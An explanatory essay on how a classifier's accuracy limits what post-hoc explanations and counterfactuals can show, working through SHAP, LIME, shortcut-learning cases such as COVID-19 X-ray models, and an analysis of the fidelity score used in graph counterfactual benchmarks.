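# How a model's accuracy limits what post-hoc explanations and counterfactuals can tell us

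## What a post-hoc explanation is and where error enters

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. It is computed after training and does not alter the model. Such explanations are needed because the models that predict best on images, text or molecules often have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by looking at them directly. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list examples from neuroscience to economics in which researchers use these explanations in the hope of learning about the phenomenon itself, not just the model. How far that hope is justified depends partly on how often the model is right.

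Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input (a loan application, an X-ray, a molecule written as a graph of atoms and bonds) and return one label from a fixed list. Developers fit a classifier to examples whose true labels they know and hold back other labelled examples to test it. The model's accuracy, written $a$, is the share of these held-out examples that it labels correctly.

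A model's accuracy means little until we compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Prado-Romero and Stilo (2022), in *GRETEL*, a software framework for testing explanation methods on graphs, use a set of 2,039 molecules of which 1,560 belong to one class, so always guessing that class gives 77% accuracy. Their artificial "Tree-Cycles" dataset has 247 graphs in one class and 253 in the other, so always guessing the larger class gives 51%. A model with 80% accuracy has therefore learned a good deal about the second dataset and possibly very little about the first. Medical data can be far more imbalanced. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled one dataset from 112,120 negative X-rays and 408 positive ones, where always guessing "negative" would give 99.6% accuracy.

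### Three kinds of explanation

Take a lender whose model computes a score from an applicant's income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

The model outputs "offer" if the score reaches 60 and "refuse" otherwise. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30, so the output is "refuse". A model this small doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, but it is a good test case because anyone can check the explanation by hand.

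An attribution gives each input feature a number stating how much it contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, in which these numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and a base value, the model's average output. SHAP calculates each number by averaging the feature's effect over every possible order of revealing the features. For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to the feature's weight times its difference from its average. Suppose a model scores applicants as $2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$, and the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, which gives a base value of 56. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, income gets $2 \times (30-40) = -20$ and debt gets $-3 \times (10-8) = -6$. Adding these to the base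 value gives $56 - 20 - 6 = 30$, the model's output for this applicant. For images, an attribution gives each pixel or region a number, and researchers call the resulting heatmap a saliency map.

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the complicated one. The best-known recipe is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie close to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. The surrogate's training labels are the model's own outputs, so the true labels never enter. For the loan model, consider a cruder surrogate with a single rule: offer if income is at least 42. Among applicants with a debt of 8 this rule matches the model every time. For someone with an income of 44 and a debt of 10 it fails, because the model's score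 is 58 and its output is "refuse". (The line between surrogates and attributions is not sharp. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear surrogate and five other methods share one mathematical form, a sum of per-feature effects.)

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, usually as close to the original as possible, to which the model gives a different label. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who was refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have received it at £45,000. The same change works in the toy model, where an income of 45 brings the score to exactly 60. Paying off the whole debt would also change the decision. Which change is "closest" depends on how we weigh a pound of income against a pound of debt, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving several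 counterfactuals is often more helpful than giving one. They also warn that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, and that this belief "need not reflect reality". In this example, the counterfactual shows that the output changes at £45,000, but not whether the applicant would repay the loan.

### Two gaps

That warning concerns one of two places where error can enter. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, gave both of them names. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures the relationships that the model has learned. If repayment really turns on job security, which the loan formula leaves out, the lender has a problem of predictive accuracy. The one-rule surrogate, which leaves out debt, has a problem of descriptive accuracy. Oh and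 Jin draw the arrangement as a chain,

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

where $f$ is the true relationship in the world, $h$ is the model that approximates it, and $g$ is the explanation that approximates the model. Anyone who uses $g$ to learn about $f$ has to cross both links.

A post-hoc method explains a model that is already trained. In Murdoch and colleagues' framework, a better method can therefore raise descriptive accuracy (how well the explanation describes the model) but cannot change predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data).

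An explanation's errors about the model and the model's errors about the world can add up or cancel out. Suppose a model that chooses between two labels is right on 90% of inputs, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%. If the surrogate disagrees only where the model is right, the surrogate is right on 80% of inputs. If it disagrees exactly where the model is wrong, it is right on every input, which makes it more accurate than the model it imperfectly describes.

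In practice, people measure predictive accuracy on held-out data, and *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) defines it that way. Murdoch and colleagues also ask whether the errors are concentrated in one class and whether the model changes dramatically when retrained on slightly less data. Held-out accuracy depends, too, on where the held-out examples came from. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The 94% figure was correct for posts from that archive but a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on posts from elsewhere.

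Descriptive accuracy is harder to measure because nobody has a list of what a large network has learned to check the explanation against. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls the gap between explanation and model irremovable for methods that can only query a model's inputs and outputs. This seems too strong as a universal claim, because someone who knows that the loan score is linear can recover it completely from three well-chosen queries. Rudin (2018) explains the difficulty better in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, at least when the model is complicated.

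### A faithful explanation of a wrong model

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such networks to see what they relied on. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The positives came from figures in scientific publications and other web pages, and the negatives came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

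The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers, the small symbols that show which side of the patient is which. To check that the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The two sources of images also positioned patients differently, and moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image raised the predicted odds of infection. On these points the maps described the model correctly, and the error was in what the model had learned about the disease.

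The heatmap exposed the fault when it highlighted a letter in the corner of an X-ray, because no doctor would mistake that for a symptom. The highlighted heart outline is more worrying. Radiologists do not routinely use it to assess COVID-19, but a reader could easily believe that they should, and a heatmap does not show whether a highlighted region reflects the disease or the hospital.

This problem can take forms other than low accuracy on new data. Murdoch and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The researchers could read each of the model's terms directly, so there was hardly any descriptive gap. One term associated asthma with a lower risk of death. That pattern was in the data because the asthma patients had all received aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed such care would have given asthma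 patients low priority.

### An unfaithful explanation of a right model

The opposite failure is easier to see in a model whose behavior is fully known. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a classifier with four yes-or-no features. According to its truth table, the classifier outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose the world follows the same rule, so the model is perfectly accurate.

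Suppose the input to be explained has all four features at 0. The output is 0 because none of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. As long as those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1, but flipping any one of them changes it. Yet the exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are 0.17 for feature 1 and −0.12 for each of the others, so the one feature that is irrelevant to this prediction has the largest absolute value.

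The arithmetic is correct. A Shapley value averages over inputs in which the other features vary, and feature 1 matters a lot across all sixteen possible inputs, because fixing it at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. It is fair to defend Shapley values as an exact measure of this broader influence. But a user who reads the ranking as a list of what this particular output depended on will form a false belief about the model, even though the model has no errors.

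Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often this happens by checking every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked at the very top, as in the example above, for fewer than 2 inputs in 1,000. These rates do not carry over to real models, because the functions are tiny and artificial, but the example shows that this error can occur even when the model is perfect.

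A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions without using the same features, so matching predictions do not show that its explanation is correct. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and makes no explicit use of race. Because both features correlate with race in the available data, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly attribute them to race.

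### Two meanings of "oracle"

In work on graphs, the model being explained is called the "oracle" because the explainer queries it without looking inside, according to Prado-Romero and Stilo. Under the definition in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022), a counterfactual $x'$ of an input $x$ satisfies $\Phi(x) \neq \Phi(x')$, where $\Phi$ is the oracle.

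In work on images, the oracle is usually a second classifier that researchers use to check the counterfactuals. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, train an additional classifier and call it the oracle. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of classifiers in place of human experts, and also uses the word in a third sense, for the true boundary between the classes. More recently, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) calls its checking classifiers "pseudo-oracles".

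So "oracle accuracy" in a graph paper is the accuracy $a$ of the explained model, while the "oracle score" of Hvilshøj and colleagues is the share of counterfactuals on which the explained model and the second classifier agree. A reader who confuses the two terms will attribute one classifier's errors to the other. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026), a graph paper, adds to the confusion by calling its checking classifier a "surrogate".

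From here on, the *model* is the trained classifier being explained, the *explainer* is the method that produces the explanation, and a *judge* is a second classifier that checks whether a counterfactual belongs to its new class. *Surrogate* means the same as it did in the loan example.

### The order of a study

Studies that compare explainers normally follow a fixed order, and Prado-Romero and Stilo designed their GRETEL software around it. The researchers first train a model or load one they trained earlier. They then run the explainer on one input at a time. The explainer queries the model and, depending on the method, may also use the dataset. Finally, the researchers score the explanations. Some scores depend only on the model, such as validity, the share of proposed counterfactuals that change the prediction (the GRETEL paper calls this correctness). Others depend only on the original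 input and the counterfactual, such as the number of edits between them. Still others use the true label, such as the GRETEL paper's version of fidelity.

Their run on the Tree-Cycles graphs illustrates these steps. The model, a support vector machine, had an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.51 for guessing. Three explainers then searched for counterfactuals of its predictions. One picks an existing graph from the dataset, and the other two alter the input until the label flips and then undo as many of the changes as they can. Validity was 0.99 or 1 for all three. However, the counterfactuals took about 570 to 580 edits on graphs that average about 307 edges, which is close to replacing the whole graph. The explainers used between about 158 and 812 queries per explanation. All three had a fidelity of exactly 0.86. Since the searches were so different, the identical score probably comes from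 the model they shared, which was trained in the first step.

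## Deciding whether the explanation is about the model or the world

People use post-hoc explanations for at least three purposes. A developer or auditor wants to find out what a model does, often in order to fix it. A scientist wants to learn about the thing the model predicts, such as a disease. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to do next. Freiesleben and König (2023) point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* that such purposes conflict ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence). Suppose a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have received the loan if she had been ten years younger. This is useless as advice, because she can't become younger, but it may be exactly what she needs to contest the decision. The accuracy the model needs also depends on the purpose.

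### Does the model have to be right?

In their survey of graph counterfactuals, Prado-Romero and colleagues write, "Only accurate model predictions will result in meaningful explanations". They define accuracy for each input as 1 if the model's label matches the true label and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this means an explanation of a wrong prediction is never meaningful.

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines what an explanation is using a well-known counterexample, a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. The training pictures show cows in meadows and camels in deserts. The classifier may do well on held-out pictures of the same kind, but it fails on pictures from elsewhere. Investigation shows that it ignores the animal and is instead a good detector of meadows and deserts. This explains the failure and suggests repairing the classifier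 by retraining it on pictures that break the link between animal and background.

Suppose 95% of the held-out cows stand in meadows and 95% of the camels in deserts. A perfect meadow detector then has 95% accuracy as a cow classifier. Its accuracy drops to 50% if each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds. When it labels a cow on sand "camel", a heatmap that highlights the sand shows the developer why. When it correctly labels a cow in a meadow, the heatmap highlights the grass. Both heatmaps describe the model faithfully. Under the survey's rule, the developer would keep the second heatmap and discard the first, which is more likely to alert them to the problem.

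The rule makes more sense for one of the survey's examples, in which a counterfactual turns the antibiotic cephalexin into amoxicillin and so points a laboratory to a better drug. If the model is wrong about which molecules work, the laboratory will waste money. But the survey also suggests using counterfactuals to detect racial bias in a system that bans users of a social network. In that case, the wrong bans are the ones most worth explaining. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers have neglected this second kind of use. They want more methods for questioning models, both to find bugs in faulty ones and to extract knowledge from those that perform well.

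### Debugging and auditing

An explanation used for debugging has to match the model, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) give an example in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They generated 20 random features and a target unrelated to any of them, so the best possible model would always predict the target's average. Their model, a large set of small decision trees, instead fitted accidental patterns in its small training set. SHAP showed which features the model relied on. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature in the test data and measures how much the error grows, rated all 20 as irrelevant because none helped the model predict the target. Both results are correct, and a developer who saw both would know that the model had learned noise.

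An auditor has to check that an explanation is faithful to the model, even if it sounds medically sensible. Schirris and colleagues took a model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from images of tissue. Based on earlier analyses of the model, they wrote an explanation that aggressive tumor tissue raises the risk score and well-differentiated tissue lowers it. To test this, they moved a small window across the slides so that one kind of tissue came into view at a time. Fat cells mingling with tumor cells raised the score, as predicted, but healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the explanation. The test needed only the model's outputs, so the researchers could run it without knowing how any patient fared.

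Accuracy also matters when we judge what debugging achieved. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem. The developer sees the test inputs, the model's predictions and the explanations, then chooses a repaired model, which is scored by its accuracy on the test data. The value of an explanation is then the extra accuracy the developer gains by having it, which may be small. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that people judged whether a model was defective mainly from its predictions, even when they also had attributions. Someone who sees several cows on sand labelled "camel" may guess the problem without a heatmap. Explaining errors is therefore a legitimate use of explanations, but we would need evidence that people find more faults with explanations than without them to call it one of the best uses.

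### Learning about the world

A scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model's explanation needs the model to be accurate. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a known formula, $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, trained three models on it, and plotted how each model's average prediction changed with each feature. A linear model could not represent the curved relationship. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had low error on its training data but much higher error on test data, and its curves were jagged. A support vector machine had low error on both and came closest to the true curves.

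No fixed accuracy threshold, such as 90%, shows that a model is good enough. If a random process flips 30% of the labels, no model can exceed 70% accuracy, and one that reaches 70% has learned every predictable pattern. In another dataset, a model with 90% accuracy may have missed an important pattern. As Molnar and colleagues note, researchers usually don't know the lowest achievable error, so they cannot tell whether a model could fit better. They can, however, compare several kinds of model on held-out data and distrust explanations of those that perform clearly worse.

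Yang, Du and Hu (2019) drew a broader conclusion in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*. People who evaluate explanations typically assume that the model is well trained, but when it isn't, an explanation can be highly faithful and still poor. Yang and colleagues therefore called for a way of judging post-hoc fidelity that also considers the model's performance, though they left open how to do it. Combining fidelity and performance into one number would be a mistake. If a study multiplies them, a model with 95% accuracy and a 60% faithful explanation gets 0.57, and so does a model with 60% accuracy and a 95% faithful explanation. A developer can use the faithful explanation of the weak model to repair it, while a scientist can't rely on either explanation. If the study reports the two numbers separately, both readers can tell which case they have.

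Oh and Jin (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argue that even perfect accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation do not show how a phenomenon works. The COVID-19 networks are their easiest case, because the error came to light at new hospitals. Suppose instead that every hospital positions sick patients differently from healthy ones, and that one model detects signs of disease while another detects the positioning. If both signals match the diagnosis in every available patient, the two models make the same predictions and are equally accurate. Adding another hospital helps tell them apart only if positioning does not always match the diagnosis there.

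A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature belongs to the disease. By assumption, researchers never come across such a patient, so they have to create the case. They could add signs of disease to an image while keeping the position fixed, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the model doesn't supply. Faithful heatmaps would differ between the two models but, as with the COVID-19 networks, would not show which feature belongs to the disease.

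Oh and Jin then remove the misleading feature and suppose that the model is right on every possible input. Even so, the model may work differently from the phenomenon. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by adding logarithms, and both get every product right. If a scientist's model happens to work as the phenomenon does, what she comes to believe about the phenomenon will be true, but only by luck, since her accuracy and fidelity scores would be just as high if the two worked differently. Building causal assumptions into the model doesn't solve this problem, because the scientist then reads off a structure that she put there herself. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that outside theory or evidence makes the suggestion worth testing, but cannot establish how it does work.

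I find no gap in this argument, but it is narrower than it may seem. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean causes, mechanisms and what would happen under different conditions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) defends a weaker kind of claim, about which features go together with which outcomes. Its example uses data on Portuguese students graded from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each additional point. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9. With suitable methods, a researcher can use such a network to estimate how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades, and how uncertain that estimate is. Whether better Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics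 grades is a causal question, and Freiesleben and colleagues agree that the model cannot answer it without further assumptions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that applied researchers often blur a more basic distinction by describing a change in the prediction as a change in the outcome.

### Advising a person

An applicant who only wants a different decision doesn't need the lender's model to be accurate. The lender relies on the model even when its prediction is wrong, so the advice works as long as it describes the model correctly and the lender keeps using it. An applicant who also wants to be able to repay needs the recommended change to improve her finances. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) describe advice that changes the decision without improving the applicant's ability to repay as "fooling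 the predictor".

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. For a linear scoring model with quadratic costs, they show that the action with the best balance of predicted gain and cost is

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

where $w$ holds the model's weights, $C$ the costs of changing each feature, $G_x$ the effects of features on one another, and $\kappa$ sets how large the changes are. The effect of the action on the person's true score appears nowhere in the formula.

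Suppose a model scores people by adding their savings and number of accounts, in suitable units, and has so far predicted everyone's true score perfectly. If both features are equally hard to change, neither affects the other, and $\kappa = 2$, the formula recommends raising each by 1, which raises the predicted score by 2. If saving helps people repay but opening accounts does not, the true score rises by only 1, and the model overrates everyone who followed the advice. When the lender notices and retrains the model, the same advice may stop working.

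When an explanation is used to advise applicants, the model has to stay accurate after people act on the advice, as well as being accurate on past applicants. König and colleagues propose designing decision systems that predict well both before and after people act, so that those who really improve also get accepted. This works only if the designers know which features cause the outcome, and lenders often don't. An auditor has no reason to consider only changes that bring real improvement. She wants to see every easy way to change the decision, including dummy accounts and, for images, changes too small for a person to notice.

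### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between model and world also arises inside SHAP. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, so it has to fill in those not yet revealed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The interventional version fills in the missing features without regard to the revealed ones, while the observational version uses what the revealed features imply about the missing ones. The two versions can differ when features are correlated.

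Take a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the output is 1, compared with an average of 0, so the two attributions must add up to 1. The interventional version gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. In the observational version, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8, so $x_2$ gets some credit whenever it comes first:

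| Order of revealing | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The 0.4 would mislead a developer, because changing $x_2$ does not change the output. It is informative about the data, where $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ well. Chen and colleagues therefore call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and recommend choosing between them based on the purpose of the explanation.

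They tested this on two problems. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This test measures the model's prediction, not whether anyone repaid. For the other problem, they took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so spreading the credit across the group helped.

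Both versions can mislead. The interventional one runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where models with similar test accuracy can disagree, as Freiesleben and König warn. They accept such inputs for debugging and robustness checks but not for most other purposes. The observational one can credit a feature that has no relation to the outcome, even when the model is perfect. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is independent of it. The model $x_1 + x_2$ is always right, and it uses $x_2$ only to remove a disturbance from $x_1$. Similarly, a model might use age to correct a blood pressure reading even if age has nothing to do with the disease.

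Let $y$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and take an input where both are 1, so that $x_1 = 0$. Neither feature alone helps predict $y$ here, but together they determine it, so the observational version gives each of them 0.5. The interventional version gives $x_2$ the full 1, because $x_1$ is at its average. A scientist who read either result as a finding about the outcome would be wrong about $x_2$, and she could not detect the error from the model's 100% accuracy. She could detect it by comparing $x_2$ with the outcome in the data, although that check also rejects features that matter only in combination with others.

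## Scoring counterfactuals when the classifier is often wrong

Like the two versions of SHAP, scores for counterfactuals can describe the model alone or the world as well. Validity depends only on whether the model's prediction changes, while the fidelity score in the GRETEL software also uses the true label. On the Tree-Cycles graphs, where the model had an accuracy of 0.93, all three explainers had the same fidelity, 0.86, because of how the score is calculated.

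### Fidelity with true labels

Prado-Romero and Stilo take their formula from a 2020 survey of explanation methods for graphs by Yuan and colleagues. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, a counterfactual $x'$ and a model $\Phi$,

$$\text{fidelity}(x, x') = 1[\Phi(x) = y] - 1[\Phi(x') = y]$$

where $1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The explainer gains a point if the model labelled the original correctly, and loses a point if the model gives the counterfactual the original's true label. The true label of the counterfactual itself appears nowhere in the formula. With two possible labels, there are four cases:

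| Original prediction | Counterfactual changes the prediction | Counterfactual does not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Wrong | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The score of −1 is strange because it penalizes an explainer for successfully changing the prediction. Suppose a graph has no cycle but the model labels it "cycle". With only two labels, any counterfactual that changes the prediction changes it to "no cycle", which is the original graph's true label. The explainer then scores −1, but it would have scored 0 if it had returned the graph unchanged.

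Studies report the average over many inputs. Let $v_c$ be the validity on inputs that the model labels correctly and $v_w$ the validity on inputs that it labels wrongly. The correct ones make up a share $a$ of the total, and each success there adds a point. The wrong ones make up the remaining $1-a$, and each success there subtracts a point. So

$$\text{fidelity} = a\,v_c - (1-a)\,v_w$$

$$\text{validity} = a\,v_c + (1-a)\,v_w$$

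If every counterfactual is valid, $v_c$ and $v_w$ are both 1, and fidelity is $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, which depends only on the model's accuracy. A method that changes one edge gets the same fidelity as one that replaces the whole graph, and each percentage point of accuracy adds two points of fidelity. Fidelity is 0 for a model that is right half the time and negative for a less accurate one, in which case an explainer that always failed would score higher than one that always succeeded.

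The highest possible fidelity is $a$, not $2a-1$. An explainer reaches it by succeeding on every correct prediction and failing on every wrong one. For the Tree-Cycles model, that would raise fidelity from 0.86 to 0.93. A developer who uses counterfactuals for debugging would still prefer the explainer with 0.86, because she wants the wrong predictions explained.

Real explainers often fail on some inputs. If an explainer succeeds equally often on correct and wrong predictions, its fidelity is $(2a-1)$ times its validity, which gives a benchmark for the published scores.

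### The published results

The GRETEL experiments use two datasets besides Tree-Cycles. ASD contains brain graphs of 101 children, 49 of them with autism spectrum disorder, and its model is a small set of hand-written rules. BBBP contains the 2,039 molecules mentioned earlier, labeled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, and its model is a graph neural network. The table compares $2a-1$ with the fidelity of the explainers whose validity was 0.99 or 1. DCE picks an existing graph from the dataset, while OBS and DBS edit the input.

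| Dataset | Accuracy $a$ | $2a-1$ | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 (DCE, OBS, DBS) |
| ASD | 0.7722 | 0.54 | 0.54 (OBS, DBS) |
| BBBP | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 (DCE) |

The formula fits every row. In their later survey, Prado-Romero and colleagues also give DCE a fidelity of 0.54 on ASD, although DCE changes about 1,012 edges per graph and OBS changes about 10. Fidelity does not reflect this difference, which would matter a great deal to someone choosing between the two explainers.

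The survey explains the tie differently. Because all three explainers always produced valid counterfactuals, it concludes that the model is "not capable of differentiating between factual and counterfactual instances". But a validity of 1 means that the model gave the original and the counterfactual different labels every time. The model's 78 correct and 23 wrong predictions are enough to explain the score of 0.54, because $(78-23)/101 = 0.54$.

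On a smaller version of Tree-Cycles, the survey replaced the trained model with a program that classifies every graph correctly by searching it for a cycle. With $a = 1$, fidelity equals validity, and the two columns of results agree for all nine explainers and settings, from 0.47 for CF², which learns which edges to remove, to 1 for DCE. A low fidelity here does reflect the explainer. A fidelity near 0.5 can therefore come from a mediocre model or a mediocre explainer, even when the other is flawless, and a reader needs the accuracy or the validity to tell which.

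In these formulas, $a$ is the accuracy on the graphs being explained, which may differ from the held-out accuracy. The survey's models were trained on the entire dataset, "as happens in production", so the 0.86 for BBBP includes molecules that the network was trained on. It is the right number for interpreting the fidelity score, but it is probably too high as an estimate of accuracy on new molecules.

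### Separating the correct predictions from the wrong ones

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives the validity on each group of inputs:

$$v_c = \frac{\text{validity} + \text{fidelity}}{2a} \qquad v_w = \frac{\text{validity} - \text{fidelity}}{2(1-a)}$$

A reader can use these to work out details that the papers don't report, provided there are two labels and the accuracy was measured on the same inputs as the other scores. For example, MACCS, an explainer designed for molecules, has a validity of 0.40 on BBBP and a fidelity of 0.23, far below DCE's fidelity of 0.72.

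| Explainer | Dataset | Validity | Fidelity | $v_c$ | $v_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACCS | BBBP | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| CLEAR | ASD | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| CF² | ASD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

MACCS changed 61% of the model's wrong predictions but only 37% of its correct ones. Had it changed 40% of each, its fidelity would have been $0.72 \times 0.40 = 0.29$. Most of the gap between 0.72 and its actual fidelity of 0.23 therefore comes from low validity, which Prado-Romero and Stilo attribute to a bug in the original code. The remaining 0.06 comes from changing wrong predictions more often than correct ones. The model's confidence may have been lower on its wrong predictions, which would make them easier to change, but the published results don't include it.

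CLEAR, which generates counterfactuals with its own neural network, and CF² have almost the same validity on ASD, but CF² looks much better on fidelity. According to the equations, CLEAR changed about half of both the correct and the wrong predictions, while CF² left most of the wrong ones unchanged. However, the survey averaged its results over ten test folds of about ten graphs each, so a typical fold has two or three wrong predictions. The whole dataset has only 23, of which CLEAR changed about 11 and CF² four or five. Fidelity also varied a lot between folds, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for CLEAR and 0.15 for CF², both larger than the 0.12 difference between their averages. I would not choose CF² over CLEAR on this evidence, and someone interested in the model's mistakes might well prefer CLEAR.

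### What random edits score

Prado-Romero and colleagues also tested a random explainer, which doesn't query the model. It picks 5%, 10% or 15% of all vertex pairs in a graph, removes the edge between each pair that has one and adds an edge between each pair that doesn't. On BBBP its validity was 0.85 or 0.86, and its fidelity was 0.62, 0.65 and 0.61 for the three settings. The benchmark of $(2a-1)$ times validity predicts a fidelity of about 0.61 or 0.62.

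CF² scored 0.63 on the same molecules, and two settings of CLEAR scored 0.64 and 0.62, so neither method did noticeably better than random edits. Without the random explainer for comparison, a fidelity of 0.62 might look respectable. CLEAR made more than 25,000 edits per molecule, on molecules that average 26 bonds, but in the survey it was trained only briefly on this dataset because the dataset is large. MACCS and MEG, both designed for molecules, scored 0.23 and 0.32.

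On ASD, by contrast, random edits changed no predictions and scored 0. The survey suggests that random edits do badly when a model relies on features of the vertices or edges instead of the pattern of connections. But OBS works by adding and removing edges, and it changed every ASD prediction with about ten edits. The rules for ASD depend on connections between particular brain regions, so random edits may have missed the connections that matter. The random explainer's score on one dataset and model doesn't predict its score on another, so researchers have to run it again each time.

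### Two numbers that do not fit

The survey lists an accuracy of 0.79 on ASD, averaged over the folds. The three explainers that always succeeded should then have a fidelity of $2a-1 = 0.58$, but the table has 0.54, which matches the accuracy of 0.7722 in the earlier GRETEL paper. The table also gives the fidelity a standard deviation of 0.00, when it should be 0.16, twice the accuracy's standard deviation of 0.08 across folds. The fidelity probably comes from a single run on all 101 graphs, like the one in the earlier paper. Using 0.79 in the calculations above would change little, raising $v_w$ to 0.52 for CLEAR and 0.21 for CF².

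The other number, a fidelity of 0.61 for OBS on BBBP, cannot be right. The survey also lists a validity of 0 and an average of 0 edits for this case, and concludes that OBS returned every molecule unchanged. A model gives identical molecules identical labels, so the two terms in the formula cancel and fidelity must be 0.

More generally, an input can score 1 only if its prediction changed, so fidelity cannot exceed validity. Anyone can check whether a published table respects this limit without access to the model or the data.

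### Whose mistake was it?

Prado-Romero and colleagues acknowledge the main problem with the score. A value of 1 means that both the model and the explainer worked. A value of 0 or −1 means that something went wrong, but "we cannot attribute the incorrect function to the explainer or the oracle" ("oracle" means the model). They trace this to using the true label instead of the model's own prediction, and they recommend several simple scores over a complex one such as fidelity.

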